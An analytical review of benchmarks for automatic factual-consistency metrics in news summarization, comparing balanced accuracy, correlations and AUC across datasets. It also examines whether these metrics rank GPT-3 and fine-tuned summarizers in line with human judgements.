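The share of consistent summaries depends on the labelling rules as well as on the summaries. SummEval and Polytope both contain machine summaries of CNN/DM articles, but the benchmark counts 90.6% of SummEval's summaries as consistent and only 6.6% of Polytope's. Polytope's annotators also marked omissions and unnecessary additions, and Laban and colleagues treated these as inconsistencies. In the QAFactEval paper, Fabbri and colleagues objected that summaries with these flaws are mostly copied from the article and factually consistent. They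 relabelled them and got these balanced accuracies:

| Metric | Average | XSumFaith | FRANK | CoGenSumm | Polytope | FactCC | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 77.8 | 63.1 | 83.9 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.3 | 60.9 | 81.6 | 60.8 | 76.0 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| DAE | 72.7 | 49.7 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 74.7 |
| FactCC | 70.4 | 56.6 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 80.2 | 77.1 | 73.6 |
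| QuestEval | 68.2 | 61.9 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 73.1 | 66.5 | 68.4 |

No metric does well on XSumFaith, the only dataset that consists entirely of XSum summaries, and DAE is no better than guessing there. A simpler method averaged 75.7%, beating every metric in the table except QAFactEval. It applies an NLI model trained only on MNLI to every pair of sentences and combines the results as SummaC-ZS does.

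The order of the weaker metrics depends on who ran the test. In Laban and colleagues' own results, QuestEval (69.4%) was well ahead of DAE (64.2%) and FactCC (62.8%), but in the later paper it came last. The new Polytope labels raised DAE by 16 points and FactCC by 19 on that dataset, but QuestEval and DAE switch places even when Polytope is excluded. QuestEval then leads by 69.2% to 64.4% in the earlier paper and trails by 67.2% to 71.5% in the later one. On FRANK alone, DAE scored 61.7% in one paper and 81.0% in the other. The two teams probably ran different versions or settings of the software, so a gap of a few points between results from different papers means little.

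The high scores on FRANK are also misleading because this dataset mixes CNN/DM and XSum. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors far more often in its 1,000 XSum summaries than in its 1,250 CNN/DM ones. Suppose a program passed every CNN/DM summary and failed every XSum summary without checking any facts. It would pass about 90% of the consistent summaries and fail about 63% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 76%. That is better than FactCC's 70.3% and close to QuestEval's 79.8%. When Tang and colleagues tested QuestEval on FRANK's CNN/DM summaries alone, it scored between 56% and 67%, depending on how old the summarizers were.

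### Correlations on CNN/DM and XSum

Fabbri and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations separately for the two kinds of articles. The QAGS columns use labels that Wang, Cho and Lewis collected from crowd workers to test their question-based metric.

| Metric | SummEval (CNN/DM) | FRANK (CNN/DM) | QAGS (CNN/DM) | XSumFaith (XSum) | FRANK (XSum) | QAGS (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
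| QAFactEval | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DAE | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| FactCC | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

QAFactEval's correlations are between 0.61 and 0.68 on CNN/DM but only between 0.29 and 0.44 on XSum. Most other metrics' correlations drop by at least as much. The main exception is QuestEval on XSumFaith.

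DAE's correlation of −0.20 means it tended to give higher scores to summaries that people judged less consistent. The set has 239 summaries, so this is unlikely to be chance. However, Fabbri and colleagues used a DAE model trained on synthetic data. Tang and colleagues later tested the version trained on human labels of XSum summaries. It reached a balanced accuracy of 75.6% on half of the same summaries, level with QAFactEval and ahead of the other metrics they tested.

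SummaC-Conv's near-zero values on the QAGS data look like a technical fault, because SummaC-ZS, which uses the same NLI model, did much better on both QAGS sets. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, also found that SummaC-Conv separated consistent from inconsistent summaries fairly well on both sets.

Even the CNN/DM correlations partly reflect differences between summarizers. Pagnoni and colleagues removed this effect with partial correlations. FactCC's correlation was then 0.36 on CNN/DM and 0.07 on XSum, while DAE's was 0.25 on CNN/DM and 0.04 on XSum. The XSum results were higher with Spearman's rank correlation, at 0.25 for FactCC and 0.28 for DAE.

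Even the word-overlap score ROUGE-1 had a partial Pearson correlation of 0.15 on XSum, higher than either. Not all papers use partial correlations; *HaRiM+* (2022) reports plain correlations on FRANK to use the same setting as other studies.

### AggreFact: old and new summarizers

Most of the labelled summaries came from systems that newer ones had already overtaken. To find out whether this flattered the metrics, Tang and colleagues combined nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and divided the summaries into three groups by the system that wrote them:

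- **Old** systems predate the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT.
- **Early Transformer** systems include BERTSum and GPT-2.
- **Newest** systems are the fine-tuned summarizers BART, PEGASUS and T5.

About 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries belong to the old group, so an overall average mainly measures performance on outdated systems. The table gives balanced accuracy by group, with a separate threshold for each dataset and group. The comparison did not include FactCC. Tang and colleagues left out two of DAE's results because DAE was trained on human labels from the same dataset.

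| Metric | CNN/DM, old | CNN/DM, early Transformer | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, old | XSum, early Transformer | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

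QAFactEval is the best metric on the old CNN/DM summaries but loses almost 19 points on the newest ones. QuestEval barely changes, mainly because it was never very accurate. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to newer systems making subtler mistakes than the old ones, which made obvious errors such as repeating themselves.

The decline also occurs within single datasets, so it probably doesn't come only from differences in labelling between the groups' datasets. On SummEval, QAFactEval's balanced accuracy falls from 81.4% for old systems to 65.2% for the newest, and on FRANK's CNN/DM summaries it falls from 77.3% to 54.7%. SummaC-Conv's accuracy rises slightly on SummEval but falls by almost 13 points on FRANK.

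A group of 34 Polytope summaries slightly distorts the results for the newest systems. The metrics' scores on this group range from 17.6% to 97.1%, and all are multiples of 1/34. This suggests that all 34 summaries have the same label, in which case each score is just the share of summaries that the metric classified correctly. Without this group, QAFactEval would score 63.5% on the newest CNN/DM summaries instead of 61.6%, which is still far below 80.3%.

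On XSum, the newest summaries are no harder than the old ones, and DAE has a clear lead because it was trained on human labels. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFact*, tested a version of DAE trained only on synthetic data. It reached 62.3% on the newest XSum summaries, compared with 70.2% for the version with human labels. On CNN/DM, the two versions were almost equal, at 65.0% and 65.4%.

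For the 2023 version of AggreFact, Tang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT with four prompts taken from other papers. Its results depended heavily on the prompt. On the newest CNN/DM summaries, a plain yes/no question gave 66.2%, while asking the model to reason step by step before answering gave 49.7%. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 gave 48.0%, and asking for one to five stars gave 55.8%. On XSum summaries by early Transformers, the star rating reached 70.6%, better than any specialized metric tested on those summaries.

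### The choice of threshold

The best threshold is usually higher on CNN/DM than on XSum. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the summaries' style. XSum summaries reword the article so much that even true ones get low scores from the metrics. Most text in CNN/DM summaries is copied, so even a small change from the article's wording may indicate an error.

A shared threshold can therefore give a metric low accuracy even if it ranks the summaries correctly within each dataset. Suppose a metric gives consistent summaries 0.9 and inconsistent ones 0.7 on CNN/DM, but 0.6 and 0.4 on XSum. Thresholds of 0.8 for CNN/DM and 0.5 for XSum would classify every summary correctly. A shared threshold of 0.65 would label every CNN/DM summary consistent and every XSum summary inconsistent, giving a balanced accuracy of 50% on each dataset.

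Tang and colleagues also tested the metrics on the newest summaries with a single threshold instead of one for each dataset. Qiu and colleagues report the same figures for several metrics but describe the setting as one threshold for CNN/DM and another for XSum. They add the missing results for FactCC, using a version they retrained on a larger network.

| Metric | CNN/DM, threshold per dataset | CNN/DM, single threshold | XSum, threshold per dataset | XSum, single threshold |
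|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| FactCC | – | 57.6 | – | 57.2 |

On CNN/DM, SummaC-Conv drops from first place to second last, and QuestEval moves to the top. The single-threshold results on CNN/DM have 95% margins of error of about three to four points, so much of this order is uncertain. QuestEval's lead over the other trained metrics was not statistically significant, but DAE's lead on XSum was. *FIZZ* (2024) averages the single-threshold results over CNN/DM and XSum, which puts DAE first with 67.8%, ahead of QAFactEval with 65.9%.

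The two settings differ in more than the threshold. ChatGPT needs no threshold when it answers yes or no, yet it scored 66.2% on the newest CNN/DM summaries in one setting and 56.3% in the other. This is probably because the first figure averages the balanced accuracies of separate datasets, while the second pools all 559 summaries. In a dataset with few inconsistent summaries, those few determine half of the balanced accuracy, so an average across datasets can swing widely.

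FactCC's poor result is largely due to its training examples. Qiu and colleagues removed altered sentences that still followed from the original or strayed too far from the article. This cut the training data from about a million examples to 81,270 but raised balanced accuracy to 67.9% on CNN/DM and 63.8% on XSum.

People checking new text often have no labelled summaries to choose a threshold with. *MiniCheck* (2024) therefore uses the midpoint of each checker's score range and notes that most checkers score near the extremes anyway. This would not work for QuestEval, whose average scores are so high that a threshold of 0.5 would probably pass almost everything.

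### Tests that need no threshold

Another solution is to measure only how well a metric orders summaries, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Here it is multiplied by 100, so random guessing gives 50.

*TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) used AUC to compare 12 metrics on 11 datasets, five of them for news summaries. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi later ran the same kind of test on these datasets, and the figures below for QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv come from their study. Neither study included DAE.

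| Metric | SummEval (CNN/DM) | QAGS (CNN/DM) | FRANK (both) | QAGS (XSum) | XSumFaith (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 81.7 | 80.9 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 71.3 |
| QAFactEval | 80.9 | 83.9 | 88.5 | 76.1 | 67.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 79.1 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 67.2 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 64.2 | 84.0 | 56.3 | 65.3 |

By this measure, QAFactEval and both versions of SummaC score similarly, and FactCC and QuestEval mostly score much lower. All five metrics still do better on the QAGS summaries from CNN/DM than on those from XSum, so badly chosen thresholds cannot fully explain the weak XSum results.

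An experiment by Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, suggests that the training data is responsible instead. They trained the same large network, T5 with 11 billion parameters, on different datasets. When trained on 100,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples, which come from CNN/DM articles, it had an average AUC of 81.2 on CNN/DM summaries and 65.1 on XSum summaries. When trained on ANLI, a general NLI dataset, it had an average AUC of 81.1 on CNN/DM and 85.0 on XSum. XSum summaries are therefore not inherently harder to check, and a larger network does not make up for unsuitable training examples.

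Honovich and colleagues also found that different kinds of metrics make partly different mistakes. They averaged the scores of SummaC-ZS, a QA-based scorer and an NLI model that reads the whole text. Across nine datasets, which included dialogue and paraphrases as well as summaries, the combined score had an average AUC of 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best single metric. All three metrics were less accurate when the source was longer than 200 words, as most news articles are.

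### Which errors the metrics detect

Overall accuracy can hide blind spots. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore had their annotators sort errors into three broad types:

- **Errors within a statement**, such as a wrong action, person, place or date.
- **Discourse errors**, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a wrong order of events.
- **Unverifiable content**, which is either absent from the article or too ungrammatical to check.

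They then left out one error type at a time and measured how much each metric's correlation with the human labels changed. FactCC did best on errors within a statement but had almost no correlation with discourse errors. DAE did best on discourse errors, and two early QA-based scorers, FEQA and QAGS, correlated negatively with them. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) repeated the analysis with three factuality models, and discourse errors were generally the hardest for all of them.

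In one of Pagnoni and colleagues' examples of a discourse error, the summary puts successful trials of a vaccine before the sequencing of the virus's DNA. The source text mentions both steps in the reverse order. A metric that checks each fact separately would find support for both.

This weakness matters more with newer summarizers. On CNN/DM, models pretrained on large amounts of text made fewer errors within statements than older models did, so discourse errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. FactCC, DAE and QAGS agreed less with the human labels on summaries from the pretrained models. Pagnoni and colleagues suggested that the artificial errors used to train entailment-based scorers resemble the mistakes of older systems.

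AggreFact distinguishes intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the article, from extrinsic errors, which add information to it. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent summaries that each metric detected, among those whose only error was in a noun phrase.

| Metric | CNN/DM, intrinsic | CNN/DM, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
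| SummaC-Conv | 62.8 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| QAFactEval | 56.3 | 79.1 | 66.8 | 55.1 |
| QuestEval | 62.8 | 72.3 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| DAE | 59.6 | 67.7 | – | – |
| ChatGPT, yes/no | 56.3 | 63.2 | 83.2 | 74.2 |

On CNN/DM, every metric detects extrinsic errors more often than intrinsic ones. On XSum, the four specialized metrics with results detect extrinsic errors less often than on CNN/DM, by 12 to 33 percentage points. These detection rates ignore false alarms, so they make ChatGPT look better than it is. It detected most of the errors in XSum summaries, but its balanced accuracy there was only 60% to 69%, so it must also have rejected many consistent summaries. About 90% of the summaries in this comparison came from the two older groups of systems.

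*TRUE* gives an example of a summary with a small error that still got a high score from a QA-based metric. French police questioned the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary said the claims were that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions generated from the summary still had the right answer, so the average score was high.

### From single summaries to new systems

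Nearly all the summaries in these datasets come from fine-tuned summarizers or older systems, so the results may not hold for prompted language models. The closest evidence on those models comes from SummEdits, a benchmark in which GPT-3.5 inserted errors into consistent summaries. On its news summaries, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi found an AUC of 81.4 for QAFactEval, 64.9 for QuestEval and 61.1 for SummaC-Conv. Errors that a model inserts on request may differ from those it makes by accident, but the low score for SummaC-Conv shows that good results on the older datasets do not always carry over.

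Honovich and colleagues preferred tests on single texts because a correlation over systems does not show how reliable one verdict is. But a metric that does well on single summaries can still rank systems wrongly, even by pass rates instead of average scores. If a metric passes the same share of consistent summaries for every system, and the same smaller share of inconsistent ones, then a system with more consistent summaries will have a higher pass rate, apart from chance. The ranking can fail when these shares differ between systems, as in this invented example:

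| | System A, copies | System B, rewords |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are consistent | 80% | 95% |
| Consistent summaries that pass | 95% | 70% |
| Inconsistent summaries that fail | 70% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy of the metric | 82.5% | 80% |
| All summaries that pass | 82% | 67% |

The metric's balanced accuracy is at least 80% on both systems, higher than QAFactEval's average on the SummaC benchmark. But it scores system A 15 points higher than system B, even though A produces four times as many inconsistent summaries.

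## Agreement with readers' preferences between systems

Goyal and colleagues compared three systems. On XSum, four of the five factuality metrics ranked the systems in the same order as readers did, with GPT-3 first. On CNN, none of the five matched the readers' order, and four ranked GPT-3 last.

Readers' preferences depend on more than accuracy, so this result alone does not show that the metrics were wrong. A second study provides a more direct test because people labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent. By those labels, GPT-3 was far more consistent than the fine-tuned systems on XSum, as four of the metrics indicated. On CNN/DM it was about as consistent as they were, yet several metrics scored it far lower.

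### What the readers and the metrics judged

The readers compared summaries from three systems:

- **BRIO** is a fine-tuned summarizer, with separate versions for CNN/DM and XSum.
- **T0** follows written instructions, but its training data included both of these datasets.
- **GPT-3** here means text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

Goyal and colleagues collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022. For each article, three people chose the best and the worst of three summaries, written by GPT-3, BRIO and T0. GPT-3's summary was chosen as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with about a third expected by chance. BRIO came second on the CNN articles and T0 on the BBC articles.

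The metrics scored summaries of other articles. Goyal and colleagues drew 500 at random from the test set of each of four standard datasets: CNN, Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom. They added PEGASUS, another fine-tuned summarizer, because BRIO was not available for every dataset. These are the average scores on CNN:

| System | Readers' rank | QuestEval | QAFactEval | FactCC | DAE | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
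| GPT-3 | 1 | 0.725 | 3.64 | 0.243 | 0.667 | −0.073 |
| BRIO | 2 | 0.733 | 3.83 | 0.182 | 0.758 | −0.053 |
| T0 | 3 | 0.780 | 3.75 | 0.201 | 0.756 | −0.061 |
| PEGASUS | – | 0.737 | 4.41 | 0.374 | 0.822 | 0.114 |

And these are the scores on XSum, with the readers' ranking of the BBC summaries:

| System | Readers' rank | QuestEval | QAFactEval | FactCC | DAE | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
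| GPT-3 | 1 | 0.806 | 2.95 | 0.398 | 0.637 | −0.263 |
| T0 | 2 | 0.796 | 2.03 | 0.222 | 0.339 | −0.304 |
| BRIO | 3 | 0.831 | 1.86 | 0.203 | 0.304 | −0.329 |
| PEGASUS | – | 0.823 | 2.01 | 0.247 | 0.360 | −0.299 |

### Counting the pairs

The readers ranked three systems, which gives three pairs per dataset. On CNN, for example, FactCC ranks GPT-3 above both BRIO and T0, as the readers did, but it ranks T0 above BRIO, so it matches the readers on two of the three pairs.

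| Metric | Pairs matched on CNN | Pairs matched on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 2 | 3 |
| QAFactEval | 1 | 3 |
| DAE | 1 | 3 |
| SummaC | 1 | 3 |
| QuestEval | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

SummaC's XSum scores are all negative, so GPT-3's −0.263 is the highest. SummaC's count of matching pairs depends on the minus signs, and without them it would be zero on XSum and two on CNN.

The count supports Goyal and colleagues' statement that no metric matched the readers' ranking on both datasets. The statement does not show that four metrics reproduced the whole ranking on XSum and failed only on CNN. Goyal and colleagues later call the metrics "completely ineffective at evaluating GPT-3 summaries", which the XSum scores contradict.

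Matching both rankings is also a demanding test. Three systems can be ranked in six different orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would match both datasets once in 36 attempts on average, and passing would have been good evidence for a metric. Failing is weaker evidence against one, because a metric can fail by swapping two nearly equal systems in a single ranking.

FactCC matches readers' preferences most often, on five of the six pairs, but its result on CNN looks fragile. Goyal and colleagues expected readers to rank the systems in the same order on Daily Mail articles, since BRIO uses the same model for both. FactCC matches two pairs on Daily Mail, as it does on CNN, but not the same two. It now scores BRIO above GPT-3 (0.370 to 0.270). Together, the five metrics match 6 of 15 pairs on Daily Mail, about as few as on CNN.

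### Preferring a summary and finding it accurate

Because the readers also cared about content and length, even a perfect factuality metric could disagree with them.

Agreeing with the readers' preferences is weak evidence that a metric detects factual errors, because two scores meant to measure general quality did so as well as FactCC in the same study. SUPERT compares a summary with the article's most important sentences, and BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model with understanding tasks. Each matches the readers' preferences on five of the six pairs, as many as FactCC and more than the other four factuality metrics. FactCC was also among the weaker metrics in most tests on individual summaries, so its good result here probably has little to do with detecting errors.

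Goyal and colleagues relied on their own reading of GPT-3's summaries to argue that the metrics had misjudged it. They report that they rarely found factual errors, but give no count. GPT-3 did make errors in other tasks. When they asked it to summarize who the defendants were in an article about an investigation, it listed several people, although the only defendant was Donald Trump.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) took 100 articles each from the CNN/DM and XSum validation sets and collected summaries from systems including BRIO, PEGASUS and the same version of GPT-3. Three crowd workers labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

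| System | Consistent, CNN/DM | Coherence | Relevance | Consistent, XSum | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| PEGASUS | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

On XSum, the workers found GPT-3's summaries less coherent than the fine-tuned systems' summaries but consistent much more often. Accuracy and relevance are therefore plausible reasons why readers of BBC summaries preferred GPT-3. Any good factuality metric should rank GPT-3 first on this dataset, and all but QuestEval did.

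Even GPT-3 imitated the flaws of XSum's reference summaries. When Zhang and colleagues included five XSum articles and their reference summaries in the prompt as examples, the share of GPT-3's summaries that were consistent fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

On CNN/DM, GPT-3's share of consistent summaries was only five percentage points higher than BRIO's, so factual errors could have decided few of the readers' choices between them. GPT-3 was also ahead on coherence and relevance. The readers' ranking on CNN/DM is therefore weak evidence about factual consistency. It is the weakest of the datasets compared, and also the one where the metrics disagreed with the readers most.

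### The size of the gap

The labels nevertheless show a real failure on CNN/DM. Several metrics gave GPT-3 much lower scores than PEGASUS. If they had merely been unable to separate systems of similar accuracy, they should have given the two similar scores. The table shows GPT-3's score minus PEGASUS's. The first row uses Zhang and colleagues' labels for CNN/DM and XSum, and the other rows use the scores Goyal and colleagues report for CNN and XSum.

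| Measure | GPT-3's lead on CNN | GPT-3's lead on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled consistent | +0.02 | +0.40 |
| QAFactEval | −0.77 | +0.94 |
| DAE | −0.16 | +0.28 |
| FactCC | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| SummaC | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| QuestEval | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The metrics use different scales, so each metric's scores are best compared across the two columns. QAFactEval scores GPT-3 higher on XSum, which matches a large difference in the human labels. It scores GPT-3 lower on CNN by about four-fifths as much, although GPT-3 has no deficit in the human labels there. SummaC also correctly scores GPT-3 higher on XSum, but it incorrectly scores GPT-3 lower on CNN by five times as much. On Daily Mail articles, all five metrics also score GPT-3 below PEGASUS.

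QuestEval has the opposite problem. Its scores hardly differ between GPT-3 and PEGASUS on either dataset, so it misses the large difference on XSum.

The metrics do better at comparing the two fine-tuned systems. All five score PEGASUS above BRIO on both CNN and Daily Mail, and PEGASUS also scores higher on the labels, by 0.97 to 0.94. The gap in the labels is small, but the agreement fits the idea that a metric is more reliable when the systems' summaries are similar in style. Goyal and colleagues noticed that systems that copied less from the article generally got lower scores.

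### Different articles for people and metrics

The readers judged summaries of news from 2022, while the metrics scored summaries of articles from datasets released before 2020. A system might do better on one set than the other. GPT-3 could also have seen some of the older articles and their reference summaries during training, although Goyal and colleagues noticed no difference in the quality of its summaries.

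This mismatch is unlikely to explain GPT-3's low scores on CNN. It could do so only if GPT-3 made many more errors when summarising the older articles than the 2022 ones, but Zhang and colleagues' workers labelled 99% of its summaries of older CNN/DM articles as consistent. The mismatch remains a problem for T0, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Without labels for T0, we can't tell whether a metric that ranked it above BRIO was wrong about factual consistency or only differed from readers' preferences.

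*Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) avoids this problem because its human and metric evaluations cover the same periods. It compares older and newer articles from the BBC and CNN. For 150 articles from each of these four groups, two people checked each summary for unsupported content. The study also used FactCC and QAFactEval.

The same could be done with the original preferences, because Goyal, Li and Durrett's data page, *zeroshot news annotations*, offers the 2022 articles, the three summaries of each and the readers' choices for download. Running the metrics on those summaries would show how often each metric gives its highest score to the summary readers chose as best. This would provide 200 comparisons of the same texts instead of six pairs of averages. Labelling the summaries for errors as well would separate accuracy from preference.

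### Rankings of 18 systems

Three systems are too few to measure agreement precisely. Zhang and colleagues compared 18 combinations of model and method, including language models of different sizes, with and without examples in the prompt. They calculated Kendall's tau between the metrics' rankings and the human rankings. They tested two of the five factuality metrics, SummaC and QAFactEval. The word-overlap score ROUGE-L serves as a comparison.

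| Metric | Consistency, CNN/DM | Coherence, CNN/DM | Relevance, CNN/DM | Consistency, XSum | Coherence, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| SummaC | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Both factuality metrics follow the consistency labels more closely than the ratings of coherence or relevance, which is direct evidence that readers' overall preferences are an unfair test of these metrics. Assuming no ties, QAFactEval's values imply that it agreed with the consistency labels on about 82% of system pairs on CNN/DM and 78% on XSum, compared with 77% and 63% for SummaC.

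The CNN/DM values are less impressive than they look, because 12 of the 18 systems have similar shares of consistent summaries, between 0.94 and 0.99. The other six range from 0.29 to 0.88. The two lowest are small versions of GPT-3 without instruction training, which also got very low ratings for coherence and relevance.

Suppose a metric could recognize the six weak systems and rank them correctly, but could only guess the order of the twelve good ones. There are 153 pairs in total, of which 66 are between two good systems. The metric would get the other 87 pairs right and, on average, half of the 66. Ignoring ties, this gives

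τ = (120 − 33) / 153 = 0.57.

SummaC scored slightly below this value and QAFactEval slightly above it. Both metrics could therefore have got these results on CNN/DM with almost no ability to rank the good systems, which are the ones a developer would want to choose between. ROUGE-L, which doesn't check facts, did as well as SummaC on this dataset.

On XSum, the systems are spread out more evenly, and most have a share of consistent summaries between 0.57 and 0.85. QAFactEval's 0.55 is better evidence here because it cannot come only from recognizing a few very poor systems. QAFactEval is less accurate on individual XSum summaries than on those from CNN/DM, but averaging over a system's summaries can cancel out many of its mistakes, as long as they do not consistently favour one system.

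*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), which compares two ways of preparing training text, does not use SummaC or QAFactEval on XSum. One reason it gives is their lower accuracy on labelled XSum summaries. Another is that one-sentence summaries usually combine several article sentences, which SummaC handles badly. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this caution is more justified for SummaC than for QAFactEval, at least for ranking very different systems.

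*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) tests FactCC, DAE and QuestEval, which Zhang and colleagues did not, but only on summarizers that copy their text from the article. It compares the metrics' rankings of the systems with six human measures of faithfulness. Even among these systems, the metrics' agreement with people depends heavily on which problems the people were asked to mark. FactCC's Pearson correlations range from −0.13 to 0.81, DAE's from 0.11 to 0.66 and QuestEval's from −0.26 to 0.27.

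### When systems are nearly tied

Kendall's tau gives every pair of systems equal weight. Reversing two systems with shares of 0.99 and 0.97 lowers tau by the same amount as reversing two with shares of 0.97 and 0.57, although only the second mistake would matter much to somebody choosing a summarizer.

The smaller difference, between 0.99 and 0.97, may be due to chance. With 100 summaries per system and one label for each, its standard error would be about 0.02, as large as the difference. Three labels per summary reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but another sample of articles could put PEGASUS ahead of GPT-3. The difference between 0.97 and 0.57 is almost eight times its standard error.

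Metric averages have the same problem. On CNN, DAE matches readers' preference for only one pair, scoring BRIO above T0 by 0.7577 to 0.7556. If the scores of individual summaries had a standard deviation of 0.3, then with independent samples of 500, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.02, roughly nine times the difference itself. Using the same articles for both systems would usually make the standard error smaller, but DAE could still easily have matched no pairs instead of one. SummaC's scores for the three systems on CNN also lie within 0.02 of each other, so its ranking of them means little. Its much higher score for PEGASUS is harder to attribute to chance.

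When systems are of similar quality, readers may not agree on a ranking that a metric could match. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarize some of the same articles in about 50 words and had GPT-3 write summaries of about the same length. Six people compared 100 pairs. Overall, they preferred the two sources equally often, but individuals consistently favored one or the other. Their agreement was 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

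The styles were very different. GPT-3 copied much longer passages, with a density of 12.1 compared with 2.07 for the freelancers' summaries. One participant who had written summaries for the study in the freelancers' style still preferred GPT-3's in 57% of the pairs. In such a case, replacing a few participants could reverse the ranking of the systems and change whether a metric agrees with it.

*On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports even lower agreement. After crowd workers disagreed about which summaries were better, the researchers carefully compared the pairs themselves, and their average agreement was only 0.044. They attribute this to the subjectivity of choosing between summaries of similar quality, and argue that stricter rules might only produce artificial agreement.

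Readers preferred GPT-3 to BRIO and T0 much more clearly than this, so small differences between systems do not explain the disagreement on CNN. Small differences do limit what can be learned from rankings of newer systems, which may all make few errors.

### Newer summarizers

Researchers have continued to use these metrics to compare language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models across many tasks, used SummaC and QAFactEval on CNN/DM and XSum. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) used SummaC and AlignScore, a newer factuality metric, to compare ways of prompting GPT-4.1 on eight datasets, including CNN/DM. Its human evaluation covered scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to articles, so it does not show whether the metrics ranked the news summaries correctly.

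*UniSumEval* (2024) checked metrics against human labels for summaries by language models and found that most language-model judges agreed with people more than QA-based and entailment-based scorers did. These older types of metric also varied more with the kind of text, which the paper attributes to their need for training on specific data. This suggests that their problems continued after GPT-3, but the texts ranged well beyond news.

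*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* shows that the choice of human judgement still matters with much stronger models. People rated summaries written by humans and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and also ranked them by overall quality. They rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human writers on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They rated the human writers above all five models on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. A metric could therefore agree with one of these rankings and disagree with another.

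The human-written summaries also did better overall, beating each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, workers rated the reference summaries for CNN/DM and XSum below those of most systems. The two results do not conflict, because the newer study used neither dataset and its texts included scientific papers and European laws. It also used none of the five metrics discussed here.

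No later study appears to have ranked current summarizers with all five metrics and compared those rankings with both readers' preferences and factual consistency labels for the same news articles. The clearest evidence against the metrics' rankings therefore still concerns a GPT-3 model from 2022.

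## What the scores respond to besides factual error

Goyal and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 scored low on CNN because it copied less from the articles. Later research supports a link between copying and high scores, and also shows that harmless rewording, added sentences and the phrasing of generated questions affect scores. The metrics also respond to factual errors, but some respond no more strongly to errors than to changes that leave the facts intact.

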